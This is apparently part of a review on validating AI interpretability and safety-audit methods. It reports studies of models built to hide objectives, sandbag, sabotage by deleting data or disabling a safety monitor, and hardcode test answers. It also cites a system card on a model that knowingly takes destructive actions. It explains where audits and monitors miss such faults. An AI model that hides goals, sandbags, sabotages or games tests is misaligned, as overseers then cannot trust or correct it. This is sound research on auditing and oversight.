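The audits of psychological measures did not examine AI, so the more specific parallels are inferences from comparing the two literatures. In both fields, researchers often offer evidence of reliability in place of evidence of validity. Psychologists report Cronbach's alpha, and interpretability researchers report averages with narrow margins of error. But interpretability measures often have trouble even with reliability, which is a more basic problem. All 26 of Hussey and Hughes's scales passed the retest, while van der Ben and colleagues found that a new random choice of passages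 could completely reorder features' autointerpretability scores. The two studies used different statistics, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

Both fields also have flexible scoring. A deletion score depends on the replacement value and on how many pixels the researcher removes at a time, much as an aggression score depends on which rounds count. The name AOPC covers two different calculations, one for photographs and one for text, so readers may assume they are the same (the jingle fallacy). The defence of the aggression task resembles Shanklin and colleagues' argument that different faithfulness measures test different claims. The defence is fair in both fields when researchers state the claim and choose the score before they see the results.

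The evidence is weaker for a third parallel, that researchers in both fields justify measures by citing earlier work. Flake and colleagues counted citations for 433 scales. Some interpretability papers appeal to precedent, for example by introducing deletion as "widely adopted", but the surveys of interpretability papers did not count how often precedent was the only reason given.

Interpretability researchers can control what they study much more than psychologists can. Korznikov and colleagues knew every direction in their artificial data, whereas nobody knows a person's true level of extraversion. Researchers can also randomise a network's weights, plant a mechanism in it, or restart it from exactly the same state. Psychologists' interventions are much cruder. Cronbach and Meehl mention a maze test whose designer argued that it measured planning because patients did worse on it after brain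 operations. People also react to being tested. In the aggression task, for example, a participant's choices may depend on the noise they received in earlier rounds.

Because of this control, known-answer tests can directly check part of Borsboom and colleagues' definition by showing whether making an explanation less accurate lowers its score. The definition also requires the attribute to exist, which is harder to satisfy if Shanklin and colleagues are right that faithfulness is not a single quantity. Researchers would then have to validate each measure for something more specific, such as how well an explanation predicts the effect of turning certain pixels grey.

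Evidence for a nomological network is easier to collect in interpretability than in psychology. Freiesleben points out that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running more tests on the same language model is easy. But interpretability lacks psychology's long experience of working out which relationships to expect. Psychologists have decades of research on what anxious people do, while it is much less clear what should follow from a faithful explanation. Colin and colleagues, for example, found no clear link between faithfulness measures and how well people predicted a classifier's output. Their result alone can't show whether the measures were invalid, faithful explanations don't help people, or the experiment was unsuitable.

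Researchers may not validate their measures even when their field has a tradition of doing so. The articles in Flake and colleagues' sample appeared 59 years after Cronbach and Meehl's paper, yet they cited no earlier validation for almost half of their scales. Interpretability researchers could likewise fail to test measures on known answers even though they are able to, and few of the papers with deletion curves in Nauta and colleagues' survey used known answers.

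## Evidence from safety audits and model releases

Anthropic audits new Claude models for dangerous tendencies before releasing them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has cited these audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the audits would catch a dangerous tendency that was present.

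Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and the audit raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. If the audit catches a share *d* of the faulty ones, then

chance of a fault after a clean audit = 0.1(1 − *d*) / [0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9 × 0.95]

For 1,000 models, this gives:

| | Audit catches 90% of faults | Audit catches 30% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models that pass | 10 | 70 |
| Sound models that pass | 855 | 855 |
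| Chance that a model that passed is faulty | 1.2% | 7.6% |

The developer sees the same clean result in both cases. With the weaker audit, that result lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 7.6%. A developer who wrongly believes the audit catches 90% of faults will underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than six.

Researchers have to estimate *d* by running the audit on models they know to be faulty, since deletion scores and autointerpretability scores don't provide it. They also have to run the audit on sound models, because an audit that flags every model would catch every fault.

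### Blind audits of models with planted faults

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another team investigates it without knowing what the fault is. Marks and colleagues ran an influential game in 2025 for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded during training and to conceal that objective. Three of the four investigating teams found the objective. The game showed that an audit can succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

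Software can repeat the auditing game from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an investigating agent (a language model with tools) found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on other models.

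They found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which looks through the training data by meaning, were key to winning. Semantic search works without access to the model's internal activity, but it needs the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. They gave a language model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This made 56 models, one for each combination.

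An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The overall results included:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied text-completion prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool was **black-box**, meaning it used only the model's inputs and outputs. Steering towards honesty, a **white-box** tool (one that reads or changes internal activity), did harm partly because steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent wasted effort investigating.

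Other white-box tools helped on some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any type of model, although they helped with one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

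A tool can also find relevant evidence without helping the audit. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found a useful clue, features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the fault. An accurate description of a feature therefore does not by itself show that an audit using it will succeed.

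The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest. If these were detection rates in the earlier example, the chance of a fault after a clean audit would be 5.4% for the easiest type and 8.3% for the hardest. They aren't quite detection rates, because an agent might notice a problem without identifying it, and because allowing ten guesses makes success easier. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an audit would report a fault in a sound model.

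*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on models with planted biases in a clinical setting. The agent's success with black-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model stated its bias. A high detection rate on models that often state their biases may therefore be weak evidence that the agent can detect bias in models that rarely do.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on five models. Two were sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test and could make a dangerous model look safe. The other three were sound, though some had harmless quirks. A team of three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes for deception. They classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three sound models, and the only model they judged fit to deploy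 was sandbagging.

With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two of the five right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses. Taylor and colleagues caution that five models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

The auditors would have reached somewhat better answers in the first phase if they had relied on the probes. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also gave false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough. Because the probes hadn't been validated, the auditors had no good way to tell how much weight to give the results.

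Treutlein and colleagues had better results on an easier problem. They tested a light version of Anthropic's release audit on two benign models and three that would commit sabotage, such as deleting data or disabling a safety monitor while claiming to fix it. They had not trained the sabotaging models to conceal this behaviour. An automated tool produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a researcher with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly.

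This audit examined behaviour and did not rely on interpretability, but it shows how any method that uses averages can miss important evidence. The automated summary and scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, individual conversations contained explicit statements of intent to sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid them. The researcher found these statements by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

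Three successes out of three also leave the detection rate very uncertain. An audit that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. At that detection rate, the chance of a fault after a clean result in the earlier example would be 6.9%.

Test conversations also may not resemble real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a "realism win rate" to measure how hard audit conversations are to tell from real ones. Giving the auditing tool real instructions, tools and code raised the score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about older, less realistic audits of cheating, but it doesn't show that other faults would appear equally often in more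 and less realistic audits.

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Auditing games test many things at once, including the auditor's skill. Narrower tasks make it easier to compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes that use a language model's internal activity to answer yes-or-no questions about text. Some probes used the activity directly, and others used a few autoencoder features. The questions came from 113 datasets and included whether a headline had appeared on a front page.

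The main comparison simulated someone who tries several methods, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and applies it to new data. The researchers ran it with and without autoencoder probes among the options. Adding an option can lower the score on new data. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on new data, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Choosing the autoencoder probe for its higher validation score lowers the score on new data by 0.02.

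With plenty of balanced data, autoencoder probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them among the candidates slightly lowered the average score on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoder probes to do better when examples were scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up noise. They found no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. When they changed the language or style of the test inputs in eight datasets, the autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary probes.

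Newer autoencoder designs had reduced reconstruction error, but the post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that this error may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task closer to safety monitoring, which was to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on some kinds of disguised requests and tested them on others. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new kinds. A probe using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, while one using about 20 features could but did distinctly worse on the new requests.

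Extra training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. This probe also did significantly worse on new requests than one trained on the original activity, which suggests the reconstruction had lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent. A monitor that uses the reconstruction can't recover that information, however well the features are described.

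The autoencoder helped the researchers find flaws in their data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts. They thought they could plausibly have found these flaws without it, given more time.

They also pointed out that average autointerpretability scores can mislead because they usually give every feature equal weight, however often it is active. Suppose an autoencoder has 990 clear features, each active on one token in 10,000, and ten unclear ones, each active on half of all tokens. With equal weights, 99% of the features are clear. But on average, about five unclear features and only 0.1 clear ones are active on each token, so about 98% of the active features are unclear.

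Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to make it write about a given concept. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two language models. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and was fluent (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

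score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The detection score is an AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5. Average results included:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
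| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

The detection results are direct evidence about feature descriptions because Wu and colleagues took the concepts from published, automatically written descriptions of the features. The fourth row therefore shows how well features detect the concepts in their descriptions. Using labelled examples to choose a feature worked much better, so for many concepts the feature with the matching description wasn't the best detector. But counting words did nearly as well as the better-chosen features, which suggests that much of this task didn't require any understanding of the model.

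Wu and colleagues acknowledge that weak descriptions explain at least part of the autoencoders' poor results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to fix this by labelling features with the topic tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With these labels, autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

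This is good evidence that the original comparison understated what some features can do. It doesn't show that a typical feature is equally useful, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best feature-label matches that passed their filters. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so the concepts may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that clearly matched the label but got a concept score of zero from the judging model. The steering score is therefore another proxy measure that needs validation.

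### Interpretability claims in model releases

Developers publish safety assessments of new models in reports called system cards. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It adds that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them.

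The claim that a model represented an action as forbidden and took it anyway matters for safety because such a model may need a different remedy from one that made a mistake. This claim is also harder to validate than one about behaviour, because an outside observer can check whether a model deleted a file but not whether it represented the deletion as forbidden.

Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, also includes a broad alignment assessment. *Section 4a*, an outside summary, reports that when the model took transgressive actions, interpretability techniques regularly revealed representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals but concluded that some risk remained.

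A companion summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes one of the tools as a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers used gradients to identify causally important features, which had names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

A feature's name can suggest more than the evidence supports. A feature called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" might be active when the model represents its own action as wrong, or whenever a text is about wrongdoing. A gradient can show that the feature affects the output, but not which of these two meanings it has.

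The usefulness of such features as alarms also depends on how often they are active during ordinary actions. Suppose a "concealment" feature is active in 80% of transgressive actions and 5% of ordinary ones, and one action in 1,000 is transgressive. Only about 1.6% of the actions that activate the feature would then be transgressive. The feature could still help researchers understand an incident they already know about, but nearly all of its alarms would be false. A statement that a feature is regularly active during transgressions leaves out how often it is active during ordinary actions and how common transgressions are.

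Some behavioural measures in OpenAI's safety evidence for GPT-6 Astra raise a similar question. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as another model, Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 60% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 30% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as updated in September, states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

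Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four main areas of severe risk, including harmful manipulation, and describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

### Whether usefulness is enough

Smith and colleagues argue for judging interpretability methods by what they let people do. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, or whether there are any, but an imperfect method could still be useful if it helped people find out whether a model was faking good behaviour. The researchers reasoned that if sparse autoencoders will one day help with such ambitious tasks, they should already do something that simpler methods can't. When the researchers found few convincing examples, they moved away from basic research on autoencoders, though they still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

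This pragmatic view has a clear advantage over relying on scores such as reconstruction error, because researchers can test directly whether a monitor catches harmful requests. A fair test on realistic requests is nearly all the validation that a narrow claim about the monitor requires, whether or not the monitor uses the model's "real" concepts.

Success or failure on a task is weaker evidence about claims beyond that task. Sam Marks, lead author on the 2025 auditing game, objected that even an autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's activity into understandable features might not produce better probes. On this view, the probing experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, and their results are little evidence about whether the features are accurate. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the probing results were only one reason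 for their change of mind, alongside other failed applications and known defects in the autoencoders.

A reader of the DeepMind post raised the related objection that a model may represent "harmful intent" slightly differently from how people define it. A probe trained on human labels will find whatever best matches the human definition, while an autoencoder might correctly find the model's own. The reader suggested testing whether features predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would test faithfulness better, although a company that wants to block harmful requests still needs the human definition.

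Successful results need the same careful interpretation, because a simpler method may do equally well. Marks and colleagues used autoencoder features to remove a classifier's reliance on gender when it processed short biographies. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected and that the result was therefore weaker evidence for the method, but argued that interpretability could still help when nobody has the data to isolate an unwanted mechanism.

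White-box tools may still be worth developing even though black-box tools currently perform better. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural methods are not robust to a model that deliberately deceives its evaluators. But they also say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural methods miss, so the possible weakness of behavioural methods isn't evidence that interpretability methods work.

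The hardest problem for the pragmatic view is that people most want to find serious faults that nobody planted, and this task rarely comes with a known answer. Researchers substitute planted faults, which may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that arose during ordinary training might be more spread out. Planted faults could also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that a model deliberately built to sandbag may be harder to detect than one that comes to sandbag by accident.

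If the audit in the opening example caught 90% of planted faults but only 30% of natural ones, its designers could run a careful, blind test and honestly report a 90% detection rate. A developer who relied on that figure after an audit that found nothing would put the chance of a fault at 1.2%, when the actual chance was 7.6%.

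## Proposed reforms and the evidence for them

A detection rate measured on planted faults is misleading only if people take it as the rate for all faults. Under several proposed reforms, researchers would therefore decide what they are claiming before they choose a measure.

### State the claim first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to decide on three things: which questions about the model an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will score a wrong answer. They can then grade an explanation *e* by its average error:

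error(*e*) = average over questions *q* of D(the model's answer to *q*, the answer *e* predicts)

D is the size of the error. Suppose the questions are what a model will score after each of two components is removed. If a circuit predicts 0.9 and 0.6, and the model actually scores 0.9 and 0.4, the average error is 0.1. Probe accuracy and circuit recovery are both versions of this formula with different questions. Researchers often choose these questions without saying so.

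This reform addresses conclusions that go further than the test behind them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A layer contains some information | A probe can read it |
| The model uses the information | Removing or changing it alters later steps as predicted |
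| A component does a particular job | Its effects fit that job and not rival accounts |
| Components depend on one another in a particular way | Disturbing one changes the others as predicted |

Experiments on songbirds show why removing a component doesn't establish what it does. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupted regions downstream, so it exaggerated the silenced region's role. Removing an attention head can instead understate its role, because later components may partly compensate for the loss.

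The wording of a claim also determines how much testing it needs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) contrasts "some circuit of at most *k* components is enough" with "no smaller circuit is enough". One working circuit proves the first claim, but proving the second requires ruling out every smaller circuit, and GPT-2's 144 attention heads form 487,344 groups of just three. The amount of testing also grows with the inverse square of the gap between a circuit's score and the pass mark, so a circuit that clears the mark by 0.02 needs about 25 times as much testing as one that clears it by 0.10.

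Stating a claim takes almost no effort, but the evidence that doing so improves research is indirect. A stated use doesn't always determine which measure to choose, as Shanklin and colleagues showed in their lending case, but it would at least let readers see the choice.

### Repeat the scoring

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for autointerpretability scores, which they had found could change greatly with the random choice of passages. Researchers score the same features several times and change one thing that should not matter. By default this is the random draw, because it is the cheapest to repeat and often causes the most instability. A score has to pass two tests:

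- Its reliability across the runs (the ICC) is at least 0.5.
- The overlap between the top features in different runs is at least twice what chance would produce.

Both thresholds are low. An ICC of 0.5 means that half the variation comes from noise rather than from real differences between features. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) required 0.9 on its own reliability checks.

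The overlap test is even easier to pass. Suppose a researcher compares the ten best features from two runs, out of 250. By chance, the lists would share 0.4 features on average, an overlap of about 0.02. If they share one feature, the overlap is 1/19, or about 0.05, which passes even though nine of the ten features have changed. The test can detect rankings that are no more consistent than chance, but a safety team choosing a few features to monitor needs a much higher threshold.

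All four scores in van der Ben and colleagues' study would have failed the reliability test when the random draw changed, since the highest ICC was 0.35. This is good evidence that the test catches a real problem. Comparing the wording of descriptions from different runs takes less work but would have missed the problem, because similar descriptions often had very different scores. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing the test as a minimum condition, not a guarantee of validity.

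They also want every paper to report five things:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Text collection | Its name, size and subject matter |
| Sampling | How many active passages, and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | The number of independent random draws |
| Explaining model | Its name and version |
| Stability | At least one measure of it |

The list leaves out the judging model, although van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the choice of judge affects scores. Researchers could fill in all five fields and still omit something another group needs to repeat the result.

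The check multiplies the cost of scoring by the number of runs. Li and colleagues paid about $1 per concept for an autointerpretability score in 2024. At that price, five runs on 250 features would cost $1,250.

### Compare with random networks and simple methods

Under this reform, researchers would report a random-network control beside every score. They would also report a simpler method's result, to show whether the interpretability method adds anything.

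Barez and colleagues make such comparisons the second of five steps in their evaluation protocol, before researchers apply the method they want to test. Their suggested comparisons include random directions, single neurons, principal components (the directions along which activity varies most) and, where labels exist, probes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the controls need not take much computation. With B random networks, the smallest *p* its test can produce is 1/(B + 1), so twenty networks can give a *p* of 0.048, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05, but only if the trained network beats all of them. Some narrower controls, such as randomly rotating a layer's activity or randomising one block of the network, take a single pass through the model or less. Sparse autoencoders take more computation to check, because researchers have to train a new one for each random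 network.

Comparing results with baselines and controls has stronger evidence behind it than most of the other proposed reforms, because such comparisons have already changed conclusions. Sentiment probes did about as well on random networks as on trained BERT, and counting words detected concepts almost as well as the best autoencoder features. Researchers still have to choose the right control. For example, shuffling the labels tests whether a probe can fit arbitrary labels, while randomising the model's weights tests whether training mattered.

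### Separate the method from the circuit

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers often check whether different methods agree. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter version of this check, the multitrait-multimethod test, in which researchers measure at least two things, each with at least two methods. Results from different methods measuring the same thing should agree more than results from one method measuring different things.

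Mechanistic Validity, a website about testing claims about circuits, applies the idea to circuit discovery. Suppose researchers look for two circuits in GPT-2, one for predicting names and one for predicting years. They use two methods, swapping activity between inputs and analysing the weights, and each method lists 20 of the 144 attention heads for each circuit. This invented table shows how many heads each pair of lists shares:

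| | Names, by swapping | Names, by weights | Years, by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, by weights | 8 | | |
| Years, by swapping | 14 | 4 | |
| Years, by weights | 4 | 13 | 7 |

The lists of 20 heads depend more on the method than on the circuit. The swapping lists for two different behaviours share 14 heads, and the weight-analysis lists share 13, but the two methods' lists for names share only eight. Two random lists of 20 would share about 2.8 heads (20 × 20 / 144), so a researcher who compared only the two lists for names might conclude that the methods confirm each other.

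The model might use many of the same heads for both behaviours. If it does, and both methods work, lists from different methods should also share many heads across the two behaviours, but they share only four. The table can't show which method is faulty, and both may be. Many of the website's worked numbers are hypothetical too, so they explain the test but don't show how real circuits would perform on it.

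Li and colleagues built a table of this kind for measures of features in a small language model. They first dropped four measures for low reliability, including an autointerpretability score. The remaining faithfulness measures correlated at about 0.5 with one another and at 0 to 0.3 with measures of readability, or how easily people can understand a feature. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the two groups measure different things.

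The difference in methods could also explain it. All the faithfulness measures disturb a feature and record the change in the model's output, while the readability measures compare the meanings of words. The faithfulness measures also agreed more when they disturbed the feature or scored the output in the same way, which suggests that method accounts for part of the 0.5.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 56 AI benchmarks and 53 models. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted that two benchmarks would rank models alike more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, were closer to rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

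These are not interpretability measures, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability may drive many of the correlations. But the study shows that the test can reveal problems that no single score would. The study took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips, but researchers with a new benchmark can reuse the published data and need much less computing.

### Run blind tests with known answers

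Before relying on an audit, a developer can have it tested on a mix of sound models and models with planted faults. The auditors should not know which models are faulty, and the people who design the audit's tools should never have seen the test models. The developer can then estimate how often the audit misses a fault, and the designers cannot tune their tools to a familiar test.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a similar rule for claims about mechanisms. Researchers would derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it blind on held-out models. They would then intervene on the mechanism, with controls, and check whether the claim holds on new kinds of data.

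Researchers can also use planted answers to check a test itself. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six circuits. The planted circuits had the ideal properties, while those researchers had found in trained models had them to varying degrees. The tests' acceptance of correct circuits is reassuring, but they must also reject wrong ones.

Blind tests take a lot of work, mainly because they need many models. To show with the usual 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of faults, an audit would have to catch 29 out of 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing that false alarms occur less than 5% of the time would take 59 sound models with no alarms. Taylor and colleagues and Treutlein and colleagues used five models each. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, but these share 14 behaviours, so they are not 56 independent tests.

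Even these small tests have exposed weaknesses in both auditors and their tools, though natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Preregister the analysis

To preregister a study, researchers publish their hypothesis, measure and analysis plan before they see the results. For a deletion test, the plan would include the replacement value, the number of pixels to remove at each step and the result that would count as success. This stops researchers from trying many settings and reporting only the best, which matters if, as *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues, evidence about circuits does not survive defensible changes to the analysis. Preregistration requires little money, but it takes time and makes it harder to change the plan later.

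Conferences, journals and outside evaluators could also make some tests compulsory. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to check whether a paper gives clear evidence on points such as held-out data, comparison with random baselines and stability across random seeds. A toy explanation of the name-predicting circuit met most of the criteria when checked this way, but failed because it was produced without trying several random starts or exploring ties between components during pruning. A conference could afford to run such a check on every submission, but the check can't show whether the tests a paper reports are valid.

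Psychologists have more experience with these reforms. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. The gap suggests much less selective reporting in registered reports, although researchers may also choose this format for riskier hypotheses.

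Preregistration alone leaves more room for unreported changes. In *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from one journal against their plans. Only two studies followed their plans completely, and only one of the other 25 disclosed every change.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists psychology's main responses to its replication crisis as preregistration, registered reports, larger samples and corrections for multiple tests. Researchers can adopt all four and still use a scale that nobody has validated. Many Labs 2 preregistered its replications and had other scientists review the protocols in advance, but most of its scales still appeared to be ad hoc. The project was repeating earlier experiments, so it inherited many of their measures.

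Openly reporting a measure's problems lets readers take them into account but may not improve the measure. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, used six rating scales for different qualities of an explanation. Answers to the questions within each scale were consistent, but the scales failed tests of whether they measured six different things. The paper reports this failure clearly, but it apparently kept the scales separate, partly because earlier work had treated the qualities as distinct.

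### Objections to standards

An early standard could entrench another weak measure. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to find circuits, already treats published circuits as "ground truth" and checks how many of their components the agents recover. Yet the score of the best-known published circuit depends heavily on how researchers test it. An agent that found a more accurate circuit could score lower because its circuit differed from the published one.

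This is a good reason not to make any one score compulsory. A conference could instead require evidence that the chosen measure works for the claim, so that researchers could replace a measure when a better one appears. Fixed pass marks have the same problem. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds in their framework may have no theoretical basis and will need adjusting with experience.

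Others object that different uses need different measures. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report five qualities: whether importance scores match real effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, stability, causal evidence and usefulness to people. They accept that testing all five may require too many resources for large studies. Mechanistic Validity gives no overall score and treats a claim as only as strong as its weakest kind of evidence. That rule is sensible for broad claims but too strict for narrow ones. A monitor that reliably detects harmful requests doesn't need an explanation that people find easy to understand. The evidence required should therefore depend on the claim, which is another reason to state the claim first.

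Researchers also need freedom to explore, because they often don't know what to test until they have made some initial observations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework, and Hu and colleagues prefer that researchers revisit the principles they propose as a project develops instead of treating them as a fixed checklist. For exploratory work, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes margins of error that remain valid however often researchers look at the results and decide what to test next.

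The exemption should end when someone uses a finding to support a safety claim. A researcher who notices a "deception" feature while exploring can publish it as a lead. Before a developer cites the feature as evidence that a model is safe, someone should test it on new data with a plan fixed in advance.

### Which reforms matter most for safety

For safety claims, the reforms rank as follows:

1. **Blind tests with known answers.** These most directly estimate how often a method misses a dangerous fault, which is what a developer needs to know after a clean audit.
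2. **Stating the claim first.** This costs almost nothing, and without it nobody can tell which faults a blind test should include or what its result covers.
3. **Preregistration, with an outside evaluator holding the test models.** A developer has a commercial interest in a clean result and can easily run many tests. An evaluator can require a plan in advance and keep the test models secret.
4. **Comparisons with random networks and simple methods.** Claims about what a model has learned depend on them. They matter less for a monitor with a well-measured detection rate, which can be useful even if a random network would give similar features.
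5. **The stability check.** An unreliable tool will usually do badly in a blind test anyway, so the check adds less there. It should come first when a claim rests on a single feature.
6. **The multitrait-multimethod test.** It requires several complete analyses and gives only indirect evidence. It is most useful for claims that are hard to test with planted answers, such as whether a model represents its own action as forbidden.
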